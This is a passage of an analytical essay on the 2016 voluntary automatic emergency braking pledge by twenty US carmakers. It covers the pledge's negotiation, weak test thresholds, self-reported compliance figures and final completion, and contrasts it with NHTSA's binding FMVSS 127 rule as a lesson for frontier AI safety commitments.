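# Voluntary industry safety commitments and binding rules: what automatic braking shows, and what it predicts for frontier AI

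## Automatic braking, and the two ways to make a safety feature standard

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent crash ahead and applies a car's brakes if the driver brakes too lightly or not at all. In March 2016, twenty carmakers pledged to fit it to nearly all the new light vehicles they sold in the United States. No law required this, and no authority could fine them for failing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which helped broker the pledge, announced that the carmakers had met it in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, published on 2 December 2026. Eight days earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes and enforces vehicle safety standards, had proposed moving the deadline for its AEB rule from 2029 to 2031 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency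 Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Under a voluntary pledge, automakers put automatic braking in nearly every new car before a federal rule requiring it took effect. The rule demands much better braking than the pledge did, so the two can't be compared on speed alone. The order of events also matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that build these models have made their own safety promises and governments have to decide how much to rely on them.

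### How the system works

An AEB system monitors the road ahead with sensors, usually radar, cameras or both. Some cars add lidar, which measures distance with pulsed lasers. Software uses the sensor signals to identify hazards in the car's path, such as other vehicles, and to determine whether a collision is imminent. If so, it triggers one or more of three functions, which NHTSA defined in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017). Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a dashboard light, a chime or a vibration, but does not brake. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver has braked too weakly to avoid the crash.

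A driver looking at a phone rolls towards a line of stopped cars, and the chime sounds. If the driver looks up and brakes hard, the system does nothing more. If the driver brakes too gently, dynamic brake support adds the rest of the force needed. If the driver never looks up, crash imminent braking stops the car or at least slows it before impact.

The main difficulty in automatic braking is deciding when to brake. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 62 mph needs about six times the distance to stop that it needs at 25 mph, and its sensors must recognise the obstacle from correspondingly farther away. Software that waits for more certainty leaves too little distance to stop, but if it acts sooner, it will sometimes brake hard for things that were never a danger and risk a crash from behind. Pedestrian AEB, which also detects and brakes for people on foot, has to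 find a smaller target, often in poor light. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

Systems sold as automatic emergency braking (AEB) vary widely in what they can do. Under the braking pledge, a system could qualify if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. The 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and to brake for pedestrians day and night.

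### Who can do what

Of the bodies that shaped automatic braking, only NHTSA can compel a carmaker to do anything. Congress gave it that power in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It writes the federal standards, orders recalls and seeks penalties. It also publishes guidance and runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), a set of safety ratings that inform buyers but don't bind carmakers. By 2017, the Congressional Research Service (2017) noted, the agency had also begun using voluntary agreements to speed up the use of life-saving technology. Unlike its counterparts in some other countries, NHTSA cannot approve or reject a car before it goes on sale.

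IIHS has no legal power. Auto insurers fund it entirely, along with its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims. IIHS tests cars on a track, rates them and publishes the results, and carmakers pay close attention. In 2024 it introduced a harder test of front crash prevention, at higher speeds, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. By the following February, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Some of that improvement may come from the mix of vehicles, since the later batch was not just the same ten SUVs, but it was still quick for a test that no carmaker has to pass. IIHS also had a stake in the braking pledge, because it co-brokered the deal, supplied the braking test and announced the results. That is a reason for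 caution about its accounts of the pledge's success.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests and rates products for buyers, also works through publicity. NHTSA and IIHS enlisted it to help monitor the pledge, as the trade magazine ISHN reported in *20 automakers say automatic emergency braking will be standard on new vehicles*. Automakers reported the share of vehicles they built with AEB, while Consumer Reports counted the share of models that included it in the base price, which is the figure a buyer choosing a model needs. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* gives both. Audi, for example, reported AEB on 99 percent of the vehicles it built in the year to August 2020, but Consumer Reports found it standard on 83 percent of Audi's 2021 models.

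The Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents carmakers in Washington. Its members make nearly all vehicles sold in the country, according to its president's testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of John Bozzella* (2025). Two associations that later merged to form the Alliance took part in the meetings that produced the pledge. The Alliance cannot write a federal standard, but it can lobby for a different one or go to court. It sued over FMVSS 127, as the National Motorists Association's *Automotive association sues transportation department over auto braking law* recorded. In January 2026, its policy chief asked Congress in *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain* (2026) to have NHTSA modernise its braking standard and give NCAP a ten-year plan. The association does not oppose all government involvement, but it wants carmakers to be able to anticipate it.

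### How a standard binds, and how a rating differs

A binding rule is a requirement in law or regulation that an authority can enforce with penalties, recalls or bans. For American cars, the Safety Act, which NHTSA reprinted in *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". The last condition means that a test must give the same result whoever runs it. NHTSA therefore has to specify the speeds, the light, the dummy car and the dummy pedestrian, including how the dummies reflect radar, rather than simply order carmakers to fit good brakes.

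Once a standard takes effect, nobody may sell a new car that fails to meet it. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer certifies its own car with a permanent label, and no official inspects the car first. The law forbids a manufacturer to issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false.

Each year, after vehicles go on sale, NHTSA's compliance office buys a sample from ordinary dealers, so that the maker cannot prepare a special one, and sends them to independent laboratories. Under the process described in NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, if a vehicle appears to fail, the maker may examine it and question the laboratory staff. Engineers review the data, and the office may open a formal investigation and tell the maker that a recall looks necessary. If the maker still declines to recall the vehicle, the agency can make an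 initial decision of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and issue a final decision. It then orders the maker to notify owners and fix the fault.

A maker can also be fined, currently up to $27,874 per vehicle and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. About 5,000 cars reach the cap. A maker that has sold 200,000 noncomplying cars would therefore pay at most about $700 per car, so the recall may well be the bigger threat.

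Self-certification narrows the gap between a rule and a pledge, because both start from the maker's own word. The carmakers who signed the braking pledge attested to their own systems' performance and reported their own numbers. Unlike a rule, the pledge gave no authority the power to order a recall when a firm fell short.

Ratings work by influencing buyers instead. NCAP listed forward collision warning as a recommended technology from model year 2011 and the two braking functions from model year 2018. At that stage, shoppers could see from the listing whether a car had a feature, but the feature did not affect the car's overall score. A carmaker that left it out risked only some lost sales. NHTSA's experience suggests that this pressure is not enough to put a feature in every car. The agency observed in 2024 that electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep a skidding car on course,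 and rear-visibility technology each reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were part of NCAP. It was also unsure whether buyers would pay as readily for pedestrian AEB, which protects strangers crossing the road, as for a device that protects their own families.

### Three kinds of promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by firms to meet a safety goal, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Such promises differ in who makes them and to whom they are made.

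A firm can make a voluntary commitment on its own, for example by announcing that all its models will have automatic emergency braking (AEB) by a certain year. This doesn't bind its competitors. The firm chooses the goal, the deadline and how to measure success, and it can quietly change any of them.

In a joint industry promise, rivals sign the same text, which makes them easier to compare and reduces each firm's fear of paying for safety while the others undercut it. Carmakers made such a promise in 2014, when they adopted principles on the privacy of drivers' data. Cain told Congress that the industry had submitted the principles to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and that the commission can enforce them. The principles therefore barely fit the definition, or fall outside it, because firms were free not to make the promise but could face legal trouble for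 breaking it once they had made it publicly.

Carmakers negotiated the braking pledge with the government. NHTSA officials met carmakers, IIHS and the trade associations in late 2015 and early 2016, and the agency put the minutes in a public docket. Officials in such talks can press for a common deadline and for published progress reports. They can also offer to hold off on regulating. In January 2016 three consumer groups (Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen) petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule on AEB in light vehicles, arguing that neither ratings nor a pledge was an adequate substitute because nobody could enforce them. NHTSA refused a year later, arguing that the pledge and the ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and that its rule-writers had more urgent work.

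The refusal left room for a rule later if the carmakers' progress proved inadequate. This preserved some regulatory threat, meaning the chance, as firms see it, that a binding rule will follow if they do not act. But the refusal also shows a drawback of negotiated promises. An agency that has helped to broker one has a ready reason not to regulate, even when a rule would require more.

### What "faster" can mean

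NHTSA argued for the pledge largely on the grounds that it would be faster than a rule. In 2017 the agency estimated that a rule, including the research that must come first, often takes six to ten years to be fully implemented in new vehicles. It estimated that taking this route would delay standard AEB by up to three years, possibly longer. Whether the pledge was in fact faster depends on which date is used for the comparison.

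One way to compare the pledge with the rule is by when each was announced. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015) records that ten carmakers committed themselves on 11 September 2015, and IIHS (2016) announced the full list of twenty on 17 March 2016. NHTSA did not publish FMVSS 127 until May 2024. The pledge therefore came more than eight years earlier, but neither announcing a pledge nor publishing a rule with a compliance date years away equips cars with automatic braking by itself.

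A more useful date is when most new cars have the feature. NHTSA estimates that about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB, seven years before the rule's original deadline. But a 2022 car that meets the pledge and a 2029 or 2031 car that meets the rule meet different standards, so it is fairer to ask when most new cars will brake to a given level of performance. The pledge set no date for braking at high speeds or on dark roads.

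People keep cars for a long time, so the whole fleet changes slowly. A new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). HLDI estimated that AEB was on 18 percent of registered vehicles in 2021 and would be on 43 percent in 2026. HLDI (2023) put the share at 23 percent in 2022 and forecast 47 percent in 2027. On those figures, more than half of American vehicles will still lack AEB eleven years after the pledge. The lag makes an early start valuable, because cars sold without AEB stay in traffic for a long time, as do cars sold with weak AEB.

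## What the carmakers promised in 2016

The first version of the braking pledge set no deadline and did not specify how well the brakes had to work. On 11 September 2015, at the opening of an enlarged IIHS test centre in Virginia, federal officials and IIHS announced that ten carmakers had agreed to make AEB standard on all their new vehicles, and urged the rest of the industry to join. The ten were Audi, BMW, Ford, General Motors, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, which together made 57 percent of U.S. light-vehicle sales in 2014. The U.S. Department of Transportation left the deadline and performance requirements to talks over the following months.

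Even so, the industry had changed its position quickly. Lowy (2015) reported for the Associated Press, in *Automakers commit to put automatic brakes in all cars*, that as recently as June the trade group for most large carmakers had opposed any AEB requirement, arguing that buyers should decide whether to pay for it. Buyers who wanted it often had to buy a package that also included heated seats or faux leather. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, objected on the day of the announcement that only a rule enforced through recalls would be enough. He also asked why a system that could stop a car from 25 mph should not have to stop it from 50.

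### The bargaining

NHTSA, IIHS and the carmakers worked out the terms in meetings between October 2015 and early 2016. NHTSA's attendance list has sixteen carmakers or groups of carmakers, two trade associations, IIHS and the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, but no consumer group.

The minutes of four meetings, reported in Lowy (2016), *Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking*, show what the carmakers wanted. On 12 November the participants discussed accepting systems that slowed a car by as little as 5 mph and letting each maker leave out 5 percent of its vehicles. Some makers wanted more time for cars with manual gearboxes. Claims Journal (2016), which carried an earlier version of the story, reported that talks on the deadline would start from "the latest date submitted by any automaker". On 9 December some makers said they could not reach 95 percent before the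 model year starting in September 2025. NHTSA and IIHS replied that nobody would take such a date seriously, and the participants then discussed whether the makers could manage September 2022.

Comparing these minutes with the final text suggests that the brokers moved the carmakers further on timing than on performance. They got a date of 2022 for most vehicles, though 2025 remained for heavier ones. The final text kept the 5 percent allowance unchanged. It also kept the 5 mph cut in speed, but only for systems that achieve it at both test speeds.

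Consumer groups joined the discussions late. Three of them had petitioned for a binding rule in mid-January, and on 29 January NHTSA met a larger group that included Consumer Reports, Consumer Watchdog and Public Citizen. The carmakers held their sixth meeting three days later, and by then the 5 mph figure had been under discussion for more than two months. According to Claims Journal, the Associated Press checked NHTSA's public docket in February and found only the minutes of the first meeting, and the agency supplied two more sets on request. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 article by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst on how NHTSA changed its methods, describes this as a general weakness of voluntary principles, because the process tends to leave out everyone but the agency and the industry. In a rulemaking, the agency has to publish a proposal and take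 comments from anyone.

On 17 March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced that twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market had signed the automatic braking commitment. The number of carmakers had risen from ten partly because Kia, Maserati and Porsche signed separately from the larger groups they belong to, so the rise in market share from 57 percent is the better measure of what the talks achieved.

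### Twenty letters with one text

Each company sent its own letter instead of signing a joint contract, and NHTSA filed the letters together a week later in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (Beuse, 2016). The shared wording says that each firm "independently and voluntarily commits", so no carmaker had any obligation to the other nineteen. The letters follow a template, which some firms did not fully complete. Ford left the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" in its clause on dates. Fiat Chrysler emailed a short note confirming that it planned to conform and attached the blank form.

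The dates depend on a vehicle's gross weight rating, the most it may weigh when fully loaded. The target year ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2023 for vehicles rated at 8,500 pounds or less, and from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 for those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, mostly large pickups and SUVs. IIHS announced that AEB would be standard on "virtually all" vehicles "no later than" the first day of those years. The letters are looser, defining "substantially all" as 95 percent of the vehicles a carmaker builds for the US market across the whole year. A carmaker that built the same number of vehicles in each half of the year could therefore meet the target by fitting AEB to 90 percent of them in the first half and 100 percent in the second.

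A carmaker could leave police and other emergency vehicles out of the count, along with any model due within twelve months to be redesigned with AEB or discontinued without a successor. Manual cars had two extra years, until the production year starting in September 2024. These exclusions came on top of the 5 percent. Suppose a carmaker builds a million light vehicles in the first target year, including 30,000 with manual gearboxes and 10,000 for police forces. It has promised AEB on 95 percent of the other 960,000, so it could sell 88,000 vehicles without AEB, almost 9 percent of its output, and still keep its promise. Consumer Watchdog (2016), in a letter to NHTSA that Ditlow and the former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook also signed, complained that the agency had never estimated how many vehicles the exclusions covered.

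A qualifying system needs forward collision warning and crash imminent braking, but not the third AEB function, dynamic brake support. For the warning, the letters borrow from tests NHTSA already used in its ratings. The alert must come at least 2.4 seconds before impact when the car ahead is slowing down, and at least 2.0 seconds before when it is moving at a steady, lower speed. A footnote in the letters drops NHTSA's test with a stopped car ahead, so the warning need not work in that situation, even though it is the only one the braking test uses.

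Each firm also promised to report its progress every year, contrary to the claim in Consumer Watchdog's letter that the text had nothing on reporting. Consumer Watchdog was right that the text had nothing on compliance testing, so nobody had the job of buying a car and checking whether it braked as promised.

### Working through the braking test

For the brakes, the letters rely on IIHS's *Autonomous Emergency Braking Test Protocol (Version I)* (2013). A technician drives towards an inflatable target shaped like the back of a car, holding a steady speed and staying off the brake pedal. Instruments record the car's speed just before the system brakes and again when the car hits the target. The difference is the speed reduction. If the car stops before reaching the target, the impact speed counts as zero. The technician does at least five valid runs each at 20 and 40 km/h, and IIHS averages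 the results. The test takes place in daylight on a straight, dry road that is level along its length, with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon and no rain, snow or fog.

The two speeds are 12.4 and 24.9 miles per hour. The announcement rounds them to 12 and 25, but the letters give 12 and 24. Consumer Watchdog read the lower figure as a quiet weakening of the test. It looks more like someone dropped the decimals, since the letters refer to the IIHS protocol for the procedure.

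A system passes if it takes 10 mph off the car's speed in either test, or 5 mph off in both. The benefit depends on the starting speed, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph hits with (15/25)², or 36 percent, of the energy it would have had without braking.

| Test result | Speed at impact | Energy left | Enough to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
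| 12 mph test, 10 mph cut | 2 mph | 3% | Yes, alone |
| 25 mph test, 10 mph cut | 15 mph | 36% | Yes, alone |
| 12 mph test, 5 mph cut | 7 mph | 34% | Only with a 5 mph cut at 25 mph |
| 25 mph test, 5 mph cut | 20 mph | 64% | Only with a 5 mph cut at 12 mph |

A system can therefore pass on the 12 mph test alone. It might slow the car from 12 to 2 mph but do nothing at 25 mph, when the car has more than four times as much kinetic energy. Another system might pass by slowing the car from 25 to 15 mph, though a crash at 15 mph is still more violent than an unbraked one at 12 mph.

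Averaging matters too. In the 25 mph test, a system could stop the car completely in three runs, miss the target altogether in the other two, and pass easily with an average cut of about 15 mph. The 12 mph test is less forgiving, since one complete miss in five pulls the average just below 10 even if the other four runs are perfect. (Such a system would still pass if it managed 5 mph at the higher speed.)

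The pledge required much less than the best cars could already do, but some systems sold as automatic braking would have fallen short of it. Automotive Fleet's *Seven Vehicles Earn ‘Superior’ Rating in New IIHS Front Crash Test* (2013) reports that when IIHS launched the test that year, the Infiniti JX barely braked at either speed, and the BMW 3 Series had a type of system that brakes for a stopped car only if it has first detected that car moving. Two Subarus avoided the target at both speeds.

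### What the low bar bought

The test had several advantages as the basis for a deal. It already existed, so nobody had to spend years on research before agreeing on a procedure. IIHS had been publishing scores for two years, so carmakers knew roughly how their cars performed. They also had a reason to care about the results, because IIHS already required automatic braking for its highest safety award. The result was a number, which left little room to argue later about what a firm had promised.

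The low threshold mattered most for getting everyone to sign. Joining was voluntary, so a carmaker could stay out if it found the terms too hard. If a few large ones had, their buyers would have been left without AEB and their rivals would have had a reason to hesitate. The brokers chose wide coverage over strong performance. The expensive part for carmakers was probably making AEB standard on cheap models, since in early 2016 it was still mostly an option on costlier ones. Lowy noted that on the Subaru Impreza it came in a package priced at $2,895. The critics' charge that the pledge only ratified what the industry was doing therefore fits the braking performance much better than the number of cars.

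The brokers settled for a pledge with no braking test involving a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcycle, none in the dark or the wet, and none above 25 mph. The speed limit was partly practical. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, explained in 2013 that faster tests risked damaging the cars, and that results at 25 mph gave a good indication of performance at higher speeds. That was a reasonable guess, but later IIHS research suggested that AEB might not work as well at higher speeds or when the vehicle ahead was not a passenger car. Leaving out higher speeds is a serious omission. The blog post *New NHTSA high-speed/pedesterian AEB Rule* (2024) quotes NHTSA's later finding that the "vast majority" of deaths, injuries and property-damage crashes occur above 25 mph.

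A system that passes only at parking-lot speeds will mostly prevent minor vehicle damage and neck injuries, and the forecasts made at the time were consistent with this. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, but gave no figure for deaths. Consumer Watchdog cited a 2014 NHTSA estimate that crash imminent braking would save about 40 lives a year, and argued that the pledge's weaker version would save fewer.

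### Which standard would freeze the technology?

The brokers' main argument for an undemanding standard, apart from speed, was that AEB was new and changing fast. An IIHS spokesman warned that a complicated regulation could make it harder for carmakers and their suppliers to keep developing their systems. NHTSA argued similarly when it refused the petition in 2017, saying that a standard written too early might stall the development of better versions. Each letter reflects this concern by stating that nothing in it prevents the firm from fitting a better system or fitting one sooner.

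Consumer Watchdog pointed out that a federal standard is also only a minimum, which carmakers are free to exceed. It argued that the pledge itself would "freeze" the technology at a low level for a decade, because its targets were so weak and its deadlines so distant. The letter gave examples of firms that were already well ahead. Honda was selling 2016 models that it advertised as able to stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary car, and Toyota planned to have AEB on 25 of its 30 models by 2017. The critics argued that if the leading firms could do this, the pledge mainly protected the slower ones.

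Both sides were partly right. A minimum standard holds technology back if its test rules out a promising design, or if meeting it takes engineers' time away from something better. The pledge's test was too easy to do much of either, whereas a demanding standard written in 2016 might have done both. But a weak minimum gives a lagging firm no reason to improve, and the history of airbags supports the critics on this point. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the prospect of a federal mandate helped drive the development of airbags, which were ready for mass use many years before the rule that finally put them in cars. They concede that forcing innovation makes less sense in a field like automotive software, where companies innovate anyway. Claybrook accepted that federal rulemaking was too slow, but thought AEB could be an exception because it was already on sale and NHTSA would not have to prove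 it was feasible.

The predicted freeze did not happen, at least at low speeds. Carrier Management (2024) reported that by the end of 2022, every car IIHS tested was earning "superior", the top rating in the 12 and 25 mph tests. The pledge alone can't explain that, since it required a much lower score. The rating gave carmakers a reason to go further, and they did so on the test that IIHS was running. Most of the small SUVs that first faced its harder 2024 test did badly.

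## How compliance was reported, and what the reports showed

IIHS could test how well a car braked automatically, but only the carmakers knew how many cars they built with the system. The public record of the braking pledge is therefore based on the companies' own reports.

### One report, from the factory to the table

General Motors' first report followed the usual steps. Between 1 September 2016 and 31 August 2017, the company built about 2.8 million light vehicles for the US market, 551,777 of them with a system that met the pledge's terms. Under its commitment letter, in Beuse, the company had until 31 October to file the share of its vehicles with such a system in NHTSA's docket, a public online file. On 21 December, NHTSA and IIHS published the first table of results by company, with General Motors at 20 percent.

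Each company counted the vehicles that carried its badge, even if another company had built them. It also had to attest that the systems it counted met the pledge's warning and braking requirements. Companies used a standard form to report the number of vehicles built and the number that complied, as NHTSA explained in 2019, though some early reports may have been less complete. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* compares 2018 with 2017 using only the reports that gave sales figures for both years.

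Nobody checked the reports independently. The pledge did not provide for an audit of the factory counts, and NHTSA and IIHS published them "as reported by manufacturer". IIHS's ratings were a partial check on the braking, because the institute ran the same test on many of the same models. A company would therefore have run a greater risk of exposure by lying about how well a popular model braked than by lying about how many vehicles it had fitted with the system.

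Some of the low figures suggest that companies counted honestly. Volvo had low-speed automatic braking on all its passenger vehicles in 2017, but reported only 68 percent because the rest lacked the forward collision warning that the pledge also required. Jaguar Land Rover, which had not attested that its systems met the requirements, reported zero for four years in a row, even though Consumer Reports found automatic emergency braking standard on 92 percent of its 2020 models.

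Other figures are harder to interpret. Tesla reported 99.8 percent for 2017, although the feature was inactive on some of its cars for part of that year. In its letter, BMW promised to count vehicles "with an AEB system", whereas the template called for a count of vehicles that conform to the specifications. NHTSA first reported BMW's 2017 figure as 58 percent, then two years later as 28 percent. A switch from counting all AEB to counting only AEB that met the specifications would explain the drop, but NHTSA gave no reason in either release. Kia's 2017 figure was revised up from 5 to 11 percent, perhaps because the first table counted only Kias with AEB as standard.

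### The record by company

The table below gives the share of each company's light vehicles (up to 8,500 pounds) with qualifying AEB, for production years ending on 31 August. The figures for 2017 to 2019 are NHTSA's revised ones. The later figures come from IIHS, which published its last two tables in *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). "95+" means IIHS gave no exact figure, and a dagger marks a number IIHS carried over from an earlier report. Some shares leave out cars with manual gearboxes, as the pledge allowed.

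| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100† | 100† |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99† | 99† |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
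| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+† |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Stellantis (earlier Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96† |
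| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| **Companies that had reached 95%** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Across all twenty companies, about 30 percent of new vehicles had AEB in the first year and about half in the second. By 2020 ten companies had reached the target, three years early, while five were still below half. NHTSA (2020) announced that the ten were installing AEB in "all new passenger vehicles", although Hyundai and Mazda were at 96 percent.

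Percentages don't show how many vehicles were involved, or whether that number fell. General Motors built 27 percent of its vehicles without AEB in 2022. If its output was close to the 2.8 million of 2017, that was hundreds of thousands of vehicles, far more than a similar percentage at Maserati or Porsche. In the year to August 2020, most companies fitted AEB to a larger share of their vehicles, but the total number built with it fell by 9 percent because the pandemic had cut production by 23 percent.

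Most companies' reported percentages rose in large jumps. Nissan went from 14 to 78 percent in one year, Hyundai from 18 to 78, Ford from 6 to 65 and Mitsubishi from 39 to 92. Fiat Chrysler stayed between 6 and 14 percent for four years. After it merged with Peugeot to form Stellantis, the new company reported 43 percent in 2021 and 96 percent in 2022. These jumps probably occurred because carmakers decide about AEB model by model, so making it standard on a few best-sellers sharply raises the overall percentage. Jaguar Land Rover's rise from 0 to 60 percent may be due as much to its attesting that existing systems passed as to any new equipment.

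Consumer Reports' separate count of models covered the coming model year, so it gave an early indication of several large increases in the share of cars with AEB. It found AEB standard on 62 percent of Hyundai's 2019 models when 18 percent of the company's latest production had it, and on all of Mitsubishi's 2021 models when 39 percent of that company's production had it.

More importantly, the two counts also differed because the companies had promised to make AEB standard but reported every vehicle built with it, including those whose buyers had paid extra. General Motors reported 24 percent for 2018, yet Consumer Reports found that none of GM's 2019 models had AEB as standard. The difference matters less as a company nears 95 percent, since few buyers can still be without AEB, but it did not disappear. Subaru reported 99 percent in 2020, while three of its models came with a manual gearbox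 and no AEB unless the buyer paid for an automatic.

### Why the 2022 deadline ended in August 2023

When the 2022 production year closed, five companies had never reached the target of 95 percent of production. Kia was one percentage point short, and Jaguar Land Rover, General Motors, Maserati and Porsche were between 70 and 75 percent. None of them had broken its promise, because the target year was just beginning. Compliance depended on the whole year's production, so nobody could know the result until the end of August 2023.

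NHTSA gave the deadline as 1 September 2022 in its 2019 release and as 31 August 2023 in its announcement a year later. The deadline had not changed, but the different dates could make it look extended.

In the target year, the share of General Motors vehicles with AEB rose from 73 to 98 percent, Jaguar Land Rover's from 75 to 99, Maserati's from 71 to 96 and Porsche's from 70 to 96. If General Motors had kept fitting AEB to 73 percent of its vehicles after 1 September and then switched to all of them, with steady output through the year, it could have waited only about four weeks and still averaged 98 percent. Maserati and Porsche could have waited about seven. The late companies must therefore have changed over at around the start of the target year, so counting over twelve months gave them little extra time in practice.

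The companies had no interim target for six years, so Fiat Chrysler, at 14 percent in 2020, had not yet missed one. An outsider reading the docket that year could not have told whether a company planned to convert its whole range by 2022 or had no plan.

### Silence after the target

Under the letters, a company that had shown it met the target could stop reporting and expect the brokers to treat its promise as kept. This clause weakened the record for the target year, which mattered most. BMW and Tesla filed nothing for 2022, and IIHS's table for the target year uses figures from earlier reports for BMW, Tesla, Toyota and Stellantis. The finding that these four companies met the target that year is therefore an assumption. It is probably safe for Tesla, which had long been at 100 percent, but less so for Stellantis, which had exceeded the target by only one percentage point.

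Honda's record shows that such assumptions can be wrong. Honda reached 96 percent in 2021, which made it an early finisher, then fell to 93 percent in 2022 because of supply-chain problems. The drop is public only because Honda kept reporting when it no longer had to. If it had stopped, IIHS would presumably have carried the 96 percent figure forward. IIHS kept Honda on the list of companies that had finished, which was reasonable because the drop came before the target year, when Honda reached 100 percent.

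Consumer Watchdog's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016) warned that a company could abandon its promise "at will, with no public notice". Annual reports made this difficult while a company was still working towards the target, but a company that had qualified could do it.

### The heavier pickups and vans

The pledge's last deadline was for heavier vehicles, such as the Ford F-250 pickup, the Chevrolet Silverado 2500HD and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van. By 2022, only five of the twenty companies reported making any for the US market. The IIHS announcements and, for 2021, Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release* show that progress on these vehicles was much slower than on lighter ones.

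| Share of heavier vehicles with AEB (%) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 62 | about 75 | 76 | 78 | no figure |
| General Motors | 0 | no figure | no figure | 6 | no figure |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0 | no figure | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nissan | 9 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stellantis | 11 | 13 | 34 | 47 | 100 |

In 2023 General Motors had AEB on 6 percent of its heavier vehicles. IIHS still counted the company as already meeting the final threshold, due in 2026, because IIHS averaged heavier and lighter vehicles together.

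A company with AEB on 98 percent of its lighter vehicles and 6 percent of its heavier ones has an average of 98(1 − *h*) + 6*h* percent, where *h* is the heavier vehicles' share of its output. The average stays at 95 percent or above as long as *h* is no more than about 3.3 percent. If the company builds a million vehicles, about 33,000 can be heavy pickups and vans, and about 31,000 of those can lack AEB. Stellantis had AEB on 47 percent of its heavier vehicles and still missed the threshold. It had AEB on 96 percent of its lighter ones, so it would fall short once heavier vehicles exceeded about 2 percent of its output.

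The companies probably did not promise an average of this kind. NHTSA (2016) told the public that the companies would make AEB standard on "virtually all trucks" in the heavier class, and the letters list that class separately, with its own date. Honda sold no vehicles in that class but promised AEB on "substantially all such vehicles" if it ever began selling them. However, the letters define "substantially all" as 95 percent without dividing vehicles by weight, which supports a combined count. IIHS read the commitment that way in 2023, when it wrote that companies would have to meet the threshold for their "entire production volume".

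By the last year, only Stellantis had not yet finished. It reported to the docket that it had fitted AEB to 100 percent of the heavier vehicles it built between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026. On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced that the pledge was complete. It acknowledged that the heavier class had no separate target, and it gave no final share for Ford or General Motors.

All twenty companies kept their promise on the combined count, but the announcement does not show whether Ford and General Motors did on the stricter reading, which is closer to what NHTSA told the public in 2016. The gap is awkward because IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in the same announcement that AEB is especially important on heavier vehicles, given the danger they pose to other road users. He also advised buyers to check the spec sheet or ask the dealer before assuming that a new vehicle has the system.

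### Which parts of the reporting mattered

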